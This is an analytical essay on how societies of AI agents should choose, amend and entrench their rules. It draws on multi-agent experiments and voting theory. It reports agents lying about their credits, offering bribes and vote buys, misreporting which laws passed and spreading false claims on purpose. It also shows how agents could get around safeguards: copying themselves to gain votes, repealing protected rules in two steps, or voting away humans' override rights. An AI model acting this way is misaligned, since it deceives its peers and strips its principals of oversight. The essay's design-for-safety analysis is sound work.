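The agents approved nearly everything, although their instructions told them to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for every proposal. Since all ten ran on one model, their agreement is weak evidence that the laws were good. The town's rules also encouraged agents to make laws. Each agent had to keep up an "influence" score, and one way to raise it was to get a proposal accepted. An agent that wanted its own proposals to pass had a reason to support others' proposals too.

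But the proposals may have deserved to pass. The agents could discuss a draft before voting, and its author could revise it, so they may have already settled their disagreements. The way the town counted votes could also hide opposition. If seven agents support a law and three oppose it, and the supporters vote first, the law passes before any opponent has voted and the record shows no dissent.

Researchers could test for rubber-stamping by adding a few bad proposals, such as a law that contradicts an existing article or one that gives all the credits to its author. If agents approved these as readily as the others, their approval would be little evidence that a proposal was good.

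### What the "healthy" band assumes

Akkil and colleagues consider it healthy if between 55% and 85% of votes are in favour. They interpret a lower share as gridlock and a higher one as a sign that voting is a formality. Emergence AI notes that the mixed town, at 63%, is within this range, but Akkil and colleagues place it close to gridlock.

These limits aren't based on any evidence, and they fit the 70% threshold badly. If each of the nine other agents independently has a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, the proposal gets the six votes it needs 36% of the time. At 85%, it passes 97% of the time. So a town at the top of the healthy band would pass almost everything, just like the Claude town.

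The band also can't distinguish disagreement among agents from differences among proposals. Suppose a town unanimously approves 70% of its proposals and unanimously rejects the rest. Its approval rate is in the middle of the band, though its agents never disagree. Another town might reach the same 70% with a seven-to-three split on every proposal. The share of proposals with at least one vote on each side would distinguish the two towns, as would the number of drafts changed because someone objected.

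A very high approval rate is a reason to check how agents are voting, but a moderate rate is not evidence that they are deliberating well. The Gemini town, for example, had a moderate approval rate but also 683 crimes.

### A law that was passed but never carried out

Only the mixed town seriously tried to replace its dead. It passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and the town hall marked this as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux. They adopted a welcome protocol and a law to restore the town's historical records, and published a letter explaining that a fourth member would help the group withstand a faulty one.

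The town's official record was therefore wrong, and the agents acted on it. When the researchers audited the agents' statements, they counted one agent's claim about Lux as misinformation because Lux did not exist. But an agent that trusted the town hall's record could have made that claim honestly. A system like this needs a check after each vote that the approved change was made.

Agents also misreported the law themselves. In the mixed town, one announced that Article 15 was active although voters had rejected it. Another voted on a proposal that failed, then claimed 37 hours after the failure that it had passed. Members could check such claims against a public list of proposals that software keeps, but the check is reliable only if the list is right.

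### Buying votes and begging for credits

To find dishonest behaviour, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions in the five towns. They then checked its flags against the records of votes and payments. This check mattered because the model often labelled true statements as deception. The records supported only 12 of its 28 deception flags in the mixed town.

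Agents often offered to buy votes but almost never completed the deal. The Grok agents made about 25 such offers in a town with only ten proposals. Across all five towns, the researchers confirmed two cases. In one, two Grok agents traded votes without any payment. In the other, an agent in the mixed town accepted credits for its vote, then publicly refused the deal and returned them. Agents also tried to bribe others to harm or pressure a third agent, but none of these attempts succeeded. Vote buying may have failed because nobody could enforce a promise, so agents that could reliably make payment conditional on a vote might trade far more.

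The Claude agents also lied, mostly about money. The researchers confirmed 18 messages in which Claude agents begged for credits and claimed to have none when they still had some. This was the highest count of any town, but the Claude town lasted much longer than some others. It averaged 1.2 such messages per day over 15 days, compared with about one per day in the Grok town, which had four over four days. A lie sent to five agents counted as five messages.

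Another 11 flags in the Claude town came from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. The agents' own articles on testable claims rewarded this kind of research, so a rule meant to promote honesty gave agents a reason to deceive one another. Nobody seems to have foreseen this when they voted.

A majority could also remove members. Akkil and colleagues list a vote as one way for an agent to die but describe no case. In a case described in Emergence AI's post, an agent called Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal and wrote in her diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The post doesn't give the tally or the others' reasons, so the case shows only that an agent can vote to remove itself.

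### Did the laws make the towns peaceful?

The Claude town had the most laws and no crimes, but the laws may not have caused the peace. Theft, violence and arson were illegal in every town from the start, and all the Gemini agents survived in a town with 12 new articles and constant arson. Akkil and colleagues count only the articles that agents added. They acknowledge that they did not study whether agents obeyed those articles, and the count doesn't show whether agents repealed any.

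Two Claude agents in the mixed town lived under different laws from the Claude town's, which allows a partial test of whether those laws kept the Claude town peaceful. The two agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude town. All three came from Kade, which had also lived in the Claude town. A Gemini agent named Flora burned Kade's home twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora and stealing from her. The low rate suggests that the model's own tendencies kept the Claude agents peaceful more than the Claude town's 32 articles did.

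Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding agents around them held them back. The difference could also be chance, since there were only three Grok agents in one published run.

### When the experimenters write the constitution

In *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), the agents could pass policies but not change the constitution. The simulation ran for ten legislative sessions with ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The researchers gave the agents traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, then had them face a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage.

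The researchers varied three features of the constitution. Elections used either first-past-the-post, in which the leading candidate in each district wins, or proportional representation. The charter contained either basic rules or principles such as protecting minority participation and putting public welfare first. Legislators debated either freely or with a mediator's help. The researchers measured power-seeking with a Power-Preservation Index, which scans what agents say and write for signs of self-serving behaviour, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate.

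| Constitution (all with first-past-the-post) | Power-Preservation Index | Policies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter with principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter with principles, mediated debate | 0.45 | 9 |

Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design can align a society of agents, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The software inserted the charter's principles into the legislators' and the prime minister's prompts, and the index searches for language that those principles discourage. A lower score may therefore show mainly that the agents followed their instructions about how to speak. The published scores cover only first-past-the-post, so they don't show whether the electoral system mattered. The researchers also published no score for mediation with the basic charter, so its separate effect is unknown. They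 acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times.

### What recurs across the experiments

Agents tend to write laws that follow their prompts. In Emergence World, Flora's role description told her to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive, and one of her first proposals was the tax on inactive agents. The requirement for testable claims closely resembles an article already in the constitution. The prompt may also explain why no group in *Internal vs. External* proposed a punishment rule.

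Agents also write rules more readily than they build ways to enforce them. Across the five towns, they added 59 articles but only two new tools, which they used nine times. In *Internal vs. External*, there was likewise nobody to impose the penalties. Groups in the fishery enacted fewer laws, perhaps because they had to write each one as a program, although their games were also much shorter.

Approval rates don't generalise. In the towns where agents voted, they ranged from 63% to 98% even though the prompts were nearly identical, so much of the difference probably comes from the models. Voters in the fishery rejected most proposed laws, so the game and the ballot probably matter too.

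The number of proposals probably depends on both the model and the game. Every town rewarded agents for getting proposals accepted, but the GPT-5-mini agents made two proposals and the Claude agents made 58. Rerunning the Claude town without that reward, and with role descriptions that don't mention proposals, would show how many of the 32 articles came from the agents' own view of what the town needed.

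## How should the rule for changing the rules be chosen and changed?

In Emergence World and *Internal vs. External*, the researchers set the voting threshold before any agent voted. A group that founds itself has nobody to do this. Its members could vote on which voting rule to use, but they would first need a rule for counting that vote, a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, credit James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock with first raising this problem in 1962, but say the two avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent.

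### Founding a decision rule

Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, try to stop the regress by having members agree on principles instead of a rule. Their "agents" are the members of any community of equals, not AI systems in particular. Five principles, or axioms, determine the first rule:

- Decisiveness: the votes alone settle whether the group accepts or rejects a proposal.
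- Monotonicity: a proposal that passes would still pass if more members approved it.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which members approve.
- Concordance: if two proposals are incompatible, so that no member may approve both, the group cannot accept both.
- Minimality: among the rules that satisfy the other axioms, the group starts with the one that requires the fewest approvals.

In a group of eleven agents, decisiveness, monotonicity and anonymity together imply that a proposal passes once it has some fixed number of approvals. Concordance rules out a threshold of five or fewer, because five agents could then pass a $100 spending limit while five others passed a $500 limit. Every threshold from 6 to 11 meets these four conditions, and minimality selects 6, a simple majority.

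Minimality is the easiest of these axioms to reject. An agent that expects others to outvote it could reasonably ask to start from unanimity, which Abramowitz and colleagues mention as a possible replacement.

AI agents satisfy some of the assumptions better than others. Ordinary software can count the votes, which satisfies decisiveness and monotonicity. Concordance is less certain, because agents that approve nearly everything, like the Claude agents in Emergence World, might approve both spending limits unless the ballot software prevents it. Anonymity excludes any scheme that weights votes by deposit or past accuracy.

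Fixed membership is the assumption that fits agents worst. Abramowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a real community must decide who belongs to it. Agents can also multiply within minutes, so a group of them needs an electoral roll before it can use the axioms. *Constitutional Choice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), a set of course slides on self-governing systems of agents, also puts the basic rules on participation before the making of ordinary rules.

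Members should also be able to reject every draft at a founding vote. Shapiro and Talmon want the status quo on every ballot, which at a founding vote means including "no constitution" as an option. They cite an example with nine voters, in which four prefer draft C, three prefer A and two prefer B. C wins under plurality, although the other five voters would all rather keep the status quo.

### Would the rule vote to replace itself?

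A group can use its voting rule to adopt a different one. Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule would win a vote held under it. A threshold of s votes is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s members prefer that threshold to s.

Suppose four of the eleven agents want a threshold of 6 and seven want 8, and each agent likes other thresholds less the further they are from its favourite, in either direction.

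| Current threshold | Change with the most support | Agents in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Raise it to 7 or 8 | 7 | Passes |
| 7 | Raise it to 8 | 7 | Passes |
| 8 | Lower it to 6 or 7 | 4 | Fails |
| 9, 10 or 11 | Lower it to 8 | 11 | Passes |

The threshold of 6 lets seven agents vote it out, while 8 survives. It is the only self-stable threshold for this group.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, a member's preferred voting threshold depends on how often they expect to support change compared with other members. Those who expect to support it more often want a lower threshold, and those who expect to support it less often want a higher one. If all members have the same chance of supporting a proposal, even 1%, they all prefer a simple majority, because each is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller.

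This suggests that agents with the same inclinations should settle on a simple majority. But the model assumes that members decide independently. If the agents are copies that always vote alike, every threshold gives the same result, so they have no reason to prefer one over another.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters, of whom three want a threshold of 2 votes, one wants 3 and one wants 4. When the threshold is 2, the last two voters can raise it to 3. When it is 3, the other three can lower it to 2. People would probably tire of this, but agents could switch thousands of times a day. A group that excludes thresholds below a majority, as concordance does, always has at least one self-stable threshold, the median of its members' favourites.

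### A separate threshold for amendments

Many constitutions use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. The pair is self-stable if no other ordinary threshold has enough support to meet the amendment threshold. In the group of eleven, an ordinary threshold of 6 survives if changing it takes eight votes, because only seven agents want to change it. Barbera and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing the threshold, is self-stable in every group their model covers. However, unanimity lets one faulty or bribed agent block any change to the threshold.

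A voting threshold is unstable if changing it takes fewer votes than meeting it. School bonds in California once needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote.

Abramowitz and colleagues' axiom of posterior consistency would have blocked this change. It requires that a change to the decision rule also pass under the new rule, and the 53.4% vote was below the new 55% threshold. In the group of eleven, the axiom would also stop seven agents from raising the threshold from 6 to 8, because the new rule would require eight votes. They could raise it to 7, where it would stay.

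The starting point now matters. If the group had begun with unanimity, all eleven agents would have agreed to lower the threshold from 11 to 8, and the four who wanted 6 could not have lowered it further. Beginning with minimality leads to 7 instead.

Posterior consistency is a useful safeguard for agents, even though it stops seven of them here from getting their way. Without it, six of eleven agents could raise the threshold from 6 to 11, and any one agent could then block every later change. An owner who controlled six agents for a few minutes could lock in whatever rules they liked.

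### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that no amendment clause can authorise its own replacement. Suber (1990) defends self-amendment in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, but accepts that Ross found a real contradiction.

Suppose the constitution contains clause 1, "A change is valid if and only if at least six members approve it". Ten members vote to replace it with clause 2, which requires eight. Ross treats an amendment as a deduction:

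1. If at least six members approve a change, it is valid, according to clause 1.
2. Ten members approved clause 2.
3. Therefore clause 2 is valid.

But six votes are not enough under clause 2, while they are enough under clause 1. The conclusion contradicts a premise, so the deduction fails. Posterior consistency doesn't help, because the clauses still conflict over future proposals even though ten votes satisfy both.

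Most people reply that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Suber explains that this did not satisfy Ross because clause 2 gets its authority from clause 1, so the deduction relies on clause 1 being valid while concluding that it is not.

Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule above the constitution that authorises members to replace the clause. Suber objects that this rule is a fiction invented for the purpose and that nobody could ever change it.

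A constitution with two amendment procedures can use each to change the other, so that neither has to change itself. For example, the agents could vote to change the procedure their principals use to vote on amendments, and the principals could vote to change the agents' procedure. Suber calls this the see-saw method but doubts that it explains how most real amendment clauses have changed.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished powers that can permanently limit themselves from powers that cannot. On this view, an amendment clause may restrict itself only if its power is of the first kind. Suber replies that permission to adopt a contradictory rule makes the rule lawful but not consistent.

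Suber's preferred solution is to drop the idea that law works by deduction. In his view, a rule is law if the people and officials who live under it accept it as law, even if its origin involves a contradiction. He reports that 47 of the 50 US states have amended their own amendment clauses and that no court has struck down such a change.

The US Constitution came to be accepted even though its ratification rule departed from the existing rule for change. The Articles of Confederation, which it replaced, could be changed only by unanimous consent of the states. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) notes that the new Constitution required the approval of only nine of the 13. Suber's book cites an argument that the Constitution wasn't properly established until ratification became unanimous, two years after it had met its own nine-state requirement.

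The logical puzzle is harmless for a group whose rules run as software, because a program can change the threshold from 6 to 8 without deducing anything. The practical difficulty is with votes already under way. If a proposal has six approvals when the threshold rises to 8, the group needs a rule for whether it passes. The simplest rule is to apply the threshold that was in force when the vote opened. But then agents that expect a rise could open hundreds of votes just before it, so the group also needs to limit the number of proposals.

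When an operator controls the software, the agents' acceptance does not determine which rule is in force, because the old rule remains if the operator refuses to load a change that the agents have ratified.

### Nomic, a game about changing the rules

In 1982 Suber invented Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. He explains in *A Game of Self-Amendment* that nearly all the starting rules govern how players change the rules. The exception is a rule for scoring points, which he made dull so that players would soon replace it.

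FOLDOC's *Initial Set of Rules of Nomic* lists 16 "immutable" rules and 13 "mutable" ones. Players can amend a mutable rule directly. To change an immutable rule, they must first pass a proposal that makes it mutable, so the change takes at least two successful votes. No rule is permanently unchangeable, including the rule that everyone must obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that players shouldn't be able to change this rule, but Suber had included it so that they could amend it. He explains that the two tiers keep the game from changing radically in just a few moves.

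Despite its name, *NomicLaw* was not a version of this game, because none of its agents' rules took effect.

A group of AI agents could divide its rules in the same way. Spending limits would be mutable, while the voting threshold, the electoral roll and the limits on proposals would be in the protected tier. But if agents can pass both votes within a few seconds, the extra vote hardly slows them down. The constitution has to set a minimum time between the two votes.

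### Setting the pace at machine speed

*Living constitutions (2026)*, which discusses the principles used to train AI models, argues that a constitution loses its function if it changes too easily and eventually misrepresents its society if it is too rigid. The usual ways of balancing these dangers work differently when the voters are agents.

A higher threshold protects more of the existing rules. Suppose seven departments want daily spending limits of $70, $80 and so on up to $130. If a change needs five votes, nobody can move a limit of $90, $100 or $110, because at most four departments want to move it in the same direction. If it needs six, nobody can move any limit from $80 to $120. *An institutional approach to constitutional rigidity* describes the same effect in a seven-member legislature. Among people, a supermajority usually takes time to form, because members change their minds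 separately. But if six of the seven departments use the same base model, an update to that model could change six votes overnight. A group could guard against this by postponing constitutional votes for a while after any major update. If it suspects that some voters are fake, it also needs the higher threshold worked out earlier.

A high quorum is safer for constitutional changes, and it is practical because agents rarely miss a vote except during an outage. If six of eleven agents depend on the same provider and it goes down, a quorum of five would let the other agents rewrite the rules, while a quorum of eight would block every change until service returns.

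International IDEA's *Constitutional amendment procedures primer* lists "double-decision rules" among the basic options for amendments. Such a rule might require two votes some time apart, which gives people time to notice a bad proposal and object. But during a two-day delay, an agent that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 5,760 decisions, and eleven such agents make more than 63,000, all under the existing rule even if it is harmful. The Grok agents in Emergence World were all dead within four days, so a two-day delay would have taken up half of that time. A delay of a few minutes would suit the agents but leave people no time to react.

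A group could allow emergency rules that take effect immediately and expire after two days unless the principals confirm them. Changes to the amendment procedure would always have to go through the delay. The group also needs to gather new information during the delay, because agents on the same model will probably repeat their first vote if given the same facts. It could test the change in a simulation, ask a different model to look for flaws, and collect the principals' objections.

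A notice period matters for the same reason. Agents can read a proposal in seconds, so it mainly benefits their principals and anyone checking the text. Owners could also use the notice period to add voters, so the voter roll should close before the notice goes out.

Limits on proposals prevent agents from overwhelming the voters. *Internal vs. External* limited each agent to two amendments per round, which allowed 12 from a group of six but would allow 2,000 from a thousand agents. A per-agent limit would also reward principals for copying their agents, so the limit should apply to each principal instead.

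The group also needs a waiting period before anyone can resubmit a rejected proposal. Because language models' answers vary at random, a bad proposal may have a small chance of passing each time it is voted on. If that chance is 5% and the attempts are independent, the proposal has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. People would object to voting on the same thing a hundred times, but agents may not. An agent could reword its proposal to get around the waiting period, so someone has to judge whether two proposals are really different.

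A rule with a sunset date expires unless the group renews it. Human lawmakers often set such dates years ahead, but a group of agents could change its membership and base models several times within a year. It would make sense to review a rule on a fixed date and also whenever the membership or base models change substantially. Each renewal should require a new vote and a report on how the rule has worked.

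If the amendment clause has an expiry date, it needs a fallback, such as a return to the previous clause. Otherwise the group could be left with no valid way to adopt a new one. Expiry dates are more useful for exceptional powers. Suber suggests that if a group temporarily gives itself an unrestricted power of amendment, it can write the expiry date into the same rule.

### When the number of members changes

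Suppose the eleven agents require a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes, to change their threshold. Four of them want to lower it. The table compares how three definitions of the requirement work if the four start copies of themselves or if some of their opponents stop running.

| Situation | Two thirds of current members | Always eight votes | Two thirds of a fixed roll of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
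| Eleven members | 8 needed, 4 in favour | 8 needed, 4 in favour | 8 needed, 4 in favour |
| The four make three copies each | 16 needed, 16 in favour | 8 needed, 16 in favour | 8 needed, 4 in favour |
| Five of the other seven stop running | 4 needed, 4 in favour | 8 needed, 4 in favour | 8 needed, 4 in favour |

If the threshold is a share of current members, the four can win in both cases. They hold 16 of 23 votes if they make three copies each, and four of six if five opponents disappear. A fixed number of votes is even easier to reach by copying, since one copy each would be enough. It also breaks the axiom of concordance once the group has 16 members, because two groups of eight could then pass incompatible rules.

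The fixed roll prevents agents from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it leaves the six survivors unable to change anything, even unanimously. Splitting an agent's vote among its copies would also keep the total number of votes constant while letting the copies vote, but it would not help the survivors either.

Growth in the number of voters can make a fixed supermajority harder to reach, even if nobody is trying to gain votes. In *Amending the Constitution*, Dixon and Holden (2009) call this "voting rule inflation" and argue that the two-thirds requirement for amending the US Constitution has become harder to meet as the houses of Congress have grown. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. A group of nine reaches two thirds 48% of the time, but a group of 99 does so only about 10% of the time, because the share in favour is usually close to 60%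 in a large group.

This effect disappears among copies that always vote alike. The proposal gets unanimous support 60% of the time whether there are nine copies or 99. Lowering the threshold to make up for growth would therefore be a mistake if most of the new members were copies.

A fixed roll seems the best basis for constitutional votes, provided the group updates it at set times and never during a vote. Adding an agent should require a vote and the same delay as any other constitutional change. Agents that have stopped running should be removed automatically, because if five of the eleven stopped, the other six could never cast the eight votes needed to remove them. The group should wait longer than any likely outage before removing an agent, or the four agents in the example could win by calling a vote while their opponents' provider was down.

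## Can some rules be put beyond the agents' power to amend?

The safeguards in the last section, such as a fixed roll and a waiting period, fail if a bare majority can repeal them. Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than ordinary rules, and a group can do this in three ways. It can set a higher threshold for amendment, such as eight votes out of ten instead of six. It can declare the rule unamendable, however many agents agree to a change. Or it can rely on a limit outside the agents' control, where software blocks the forbidden action or only a person outside the group may change the rule.

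Every group of agents has some limits of this last kind. Lee and colleagues include them in their definition of an agent society, whose members must operate under constraints set by the host platform. In *Internal vs. External*, agents could rewrite their constitution but not the software that counted their votes.

### The two-step route around a protected rule

Suppose clause 5 of a constitution guarantees each of ten departments at least $40 of the daily $1,000 budget. Clause 12 requires eight of the ten agents' votes to change clause 5, but clause 12 is itself an ordinary rule, which six votes can change. If six agents want to end the guarantee, they can repeal clause 12, which makes clause 5 an ordinary rule too, and then repeal clause 5 with the same six votes. They could hold both votes within a minute.

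Talmon and Shapiro (2021) describe a version of this problem in a conference poster. If a simple majority can change the voting threshold, three fifths of the voters can lower a two-thirds requirement to three fifths and then pass whatever they like. The axiom of posterior consistency doesn't prevent this, because three fifths is also enough under the new threshold.

Self-entrenchment fixes this by making the protecting clause cover itself too. If clause 12 requires eight votes to change either clause 5 or clause 12, the six agents can't change clause 12 first and then clause 5. In the system designed by Abramowitz and colleagues, only a supermajority of the current size can change the size of the supermajority. In Emergence World, Article 1 set a 70% requirement for every amendment, including amendments to Article 1.

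Even if clause 5 is self-entrenched, the six agents can still change other rules it depends on. If an ordinary vote can expel members, they can expel three of their four opponents and become six of seven, or 86%, which exceeds an 80% requirement. If the clause instead requires a fixed eight votes, they can admit two allies. They can also leave the guarantee alone and redefine "department" so that it covers fewer members. Clause 5 is therefore secure only if the rules on membership, quorum and definitions have the same protection, and each rule protected this way makes the constitution harder to correct.

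A bare majority could also abuse entrenchment by using six votes to adopt a rule that takes eight to repeal. A group can prevent this by requiring as many votes to protect a rule as to remove the protection.

### Clauses that no vote may change

Some human constitutions have unamendable clauses, often called eternity clauses. The best known, Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The clause doesn't list itself among the protected provisions, which seems to allow repealing it first and then amending what it protected, but German constitutional lawyers generally hold that it implicitly protects itself.

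Portugal's 1976 constitution listed principles that every amendment had to respect, including collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament rewrote that list, in the same revision that opened the way for large-scale privatisation.

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai explains in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) why a court may strike down an amendment that followed the correct procedure. The people delegate the amending power to the legislature through the constitution, and a delegate may not destroy the source of its own authority. India's Supreme Court similarly held in 1973 that parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", although the text contains no such limit. On Roznai's account, the people keep the power to write a new constitution. The legal scholar William Partlett calls it an axiom of democratic theory that the people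 hold this "constituent power" outside the normal legal system, though he later qualifies this claim.

Governments have also got around eternity clauses without amending them. An 1884 French law put the republican form of government beyond amendment. In July 1940 parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain write a new constitution, and he used that power to set up an authoritarian state. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from serving again and made the ban unamendable. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban could not apply, and the sitting president won re-election in 2017.

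Roznai's argument fits AI proxies well because their power to amend is delegated. Their principals can shut the group down and start another with a different constitution. The argument would not settle what agents with interests of their own may do, since nobody could simply assume that their authority came from someone else.

Human experience also suggests that an unamendable clause works only as well as the judges who decide whether it has been violated. Judges that run on the same base model as the voters will probably interpret the clause as the voters did. Agents can also replace a constitution more easily than a nation can, by copying themselves into a new group without the clause. That matters less if the shared money stays behind, so the group should keep it in an account that a departing majority can't empty.

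### When one model fills the electorate

A higher threshold protects a rule when some voters are likely to see a danger that others miss. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of approving a harmful amendment, agents that share a model always vote the same way, and different models err independently. The table shows how often the amendment passes with ten independent agents, with agents on three base models, and with ten agents on one model.

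| Electorate | Six votes needed | Seven votes needed | Nine votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent agents | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.0004% |
| Five agents on model A, three on B, two on C | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Ten agents on one model | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ten agents that vote alike meet a 90% threshold as easily as a 70% one. Suppose instead that five agents run model A, three run model B and two run model C, and that agents running the same model vote alike. Raising the requirement from six votes to seven then makes no difference, because either way an amendment needs model A and one of the others. With a nine-vote requirement, a bad amendment passes only if all three models wrongly support it.

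Votes in the Claude town in Emergence World suggest that a higher threshold might do little in practice. At most eight of the 332 recorded votes were not in favour. Two opponents could block a proposal under a 90% threshold, so those eight votes could have defeated at most four of the 58 proposals, compared with two under the actual 70% threshold. This estimate is rough because voting seems to have stopped once a proposal had enough support, so a higher threshold would have brought in more votes and perhaps more opposition.

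A group whose agents share a model therefore gains more from adding a different kind of voter than from raising the voting threshold. It could require approval from the principals or from agents on several base models, although models from different companies also share errors.

### Limits in text and limits in code

Emergence World shows the difference between forbidding an action and preventing it. Its rules made theft and arson illegal, but its designers deliberately left agents able to commit both, and the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes. The software did, however, prevent agents from voting anywhere except the town hall. Akkil and colleagues explain that it blocks a call that fails such a condition, regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts.

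A limit in code can also leave gaps, as the checker in Rehm's fishery shows. It blocks laws that create fish or cap an agent's catch so low that the agent would starve, but a majority can still pass a law expelling that agent. In the runs where one agent made the laws alone, the checker blocked the ruler's expulsion and protected nobody else, except that one agent always had to remain.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* gives an invented example in which the protected rule limits occupied rooms to 28°C. An office building receives a request from the electricity grid to use less power on a hot afternoon, and the building's agent proposes to cool the rooms less. Software predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, adds one degree for possible error, and rejects the plan because the rooms might reach 28.5°C. The agent submits a gentler plan with a worst case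 of 27.9°C, and the software accepts it. The exchange takes less than a minute.

The tenant's agent may relax the building's ordinary comfort limit by one degree if it records its consent. Changing the 28°C ceiling requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's approval. But if someone cut the error margin from one degree to 0.4, the first plan would no longer break the ceiling, even though nobody had amended the ceiling. Only the ordinary comfort limit would still block the plan. Whoever sets the margin therefore shares control of the ceiling, much as a court that reinterprets a clause shares control of the clause. The research agenda therefore calls for open calibration records, a log of every change to the enforcing software, and a way to appeal to human auditors.

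Another way to put rules in code is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for governing agents across the internet, would encode agents' constitutions in such contracts. On Ethereum, the intended blockchain, nobody can normally edit a contract's code once it is running. Developers who want to be able to correct mistakes later often use two contracts. One holds the money and passes each request to the other, which contains the rules. Whoever controls the first contract can direct it to a new set of rules. If the agents control it by vote, only a voting threshold again protects the rules.

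A non-upgradeable contract cannot be edited, even to fix mistakes, but it still depends on people continuing to run it. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, to drain about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. Nobody could patch the contract, so most of the network's users adopted a new version of the blockchain that moved the money back, while a minority kept running the old one.

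A charter can also reserve the power to amend it for a person. Schneider (2026), in *Community Governance Constitution*, published a test charter for an online community that works with a bot. Members may propose changes, but one human administrator makes every final decision, interprets the charter and may amend it at any time. The bot's software has no governance rules written into it. Instead, a language model reads the charter to find out how to proceed, so a member might persuade the model that the administrator had approved a change. The administrator's exclusive power to amend is much more secure if the administrator also controls the computer on which the bot runs.

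| Limit | Who can change it | Role of the agents' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Checker in the fishery | The experimenter | None |
| Software conditions in Emergence World | The company that runs the simulation | A 70% vote can change some simulation settings |
| Temperature ceiling in the building | Every class of party together, with a person's approval | Agents can consent for the parties they represent |
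| Upgradeable smart contract | Whoever controls the switch | Decisive if a vote controls the switch |
| Non-upgradeable smart contract | Nobody, unless users change the blockchain itself | None |
| Schneider's charter | The administrator | Members can only propose |

### Is it wise to make a rule permanent?

Entrenchment protects members who expect to lose votes. The four departments that rely on the $40 guarantee would have little reason to stay in the group if the other six could end it whenever the budget ran short. Entrenchment also protects people's authority over agents. *Governance by Design* lists transparency, recourse and the power to override agents among the rights that a constitution should give human principals. If those rights were not entrenched, the agents could vote to repeal them.

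Safety is another reason to put some rules beyond the agents' power to amend, because their votes can be easy to sway. Under fatal scarcity in the fishery, agents approved their own removal on 91% of ballots after a note that urged sacrifice for the group, but on only 2.5% after one that urged self-interest. If agents may vote to remove a safety rule, anyone who can put text in front of them may be able to get it removed. Swaying the agents' votes can't remove a limit outside their control, though people can still deceive the person who controls it.

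The main argument against entrenchment is that it preserves mistakes, as in The DAO. A rule that was right when adopted can also become harmful. The evolved constitution in *Internal vs. External* fell from first place to last once contributing to the common pool stopped being worthwhile. Its agents could not change it, though they might not have done so in time even if they could.

In the fishery, a cap of ten fish for each of the five agents is safe when the lake holds 100. If the lake's capacity fell to 56 and the cap stayed in place, the agents could take 50 and leave six, which would grow back to only 12. A rule against taking more than half the fish would preserve the lake at either size. A group that wants lasting protection should therefore entrench the aim, or a formula that expresses it, and leave the current number easy to change.

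Rules written as formulas can still fail, because half of a 56-fish lake can't feed five agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* cites formal results showing that rules alone can't secure everyone's welfare unless they anticipate every contingency. Someone therefore has to be able to respond to events the rules didn't anticipate.

Entrenching a rule also raises a question of legitimacy, because the agents and principals who adopt it bind those who join later. Talmon and Shapiro warn that a rule that is too hard to change can lead to revolt. For AI agents, revolt may just mean leaving to start another group, which takes them little effort.

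*Living constitutions*, which concerns the principles used to train a national AI model, suggests keeping commitments based on human rights and democratic values relatively fixed while leaving practical provisions open to revision. Where people still disagree after informed discussion, the text would include the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing. To prevent overuse, this would apply only to disagreements about values, not facts, and only when a group holds the minority view rather than a few individuals. The same test could help agents decide what to entrench. A rule that one group of principals still opposes because of its values is a poor candidate, unless the rule is meant to protect a minority from the others. If the same group loses in several successive versions, that is also a warning that others have captured the process.

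### Matching the protection to the rule

The research agenda on buildings gives three conditions for blocking an action in software: the harm is immediate, it falls on people who can't renegotiate, and the software can check for it in time. The temperature ceiling meets all three. The building's carbon limit doesn't, because one afternoon adds little carbon and forecasts are uncertain. Auditors would instead check the metered total afterwards and penalise repeated breaches. These conditions and the weaknesses of voting among similar agents suggest the following division.

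| Rule | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and division of work | Ordinary majority | Mistakes are cheap and conditions change often |
| Voting threshold, electoral roll, quorum and key definitions | Self-entrenched supermajority, a delay and the principals' approval | The other protections depend on them |
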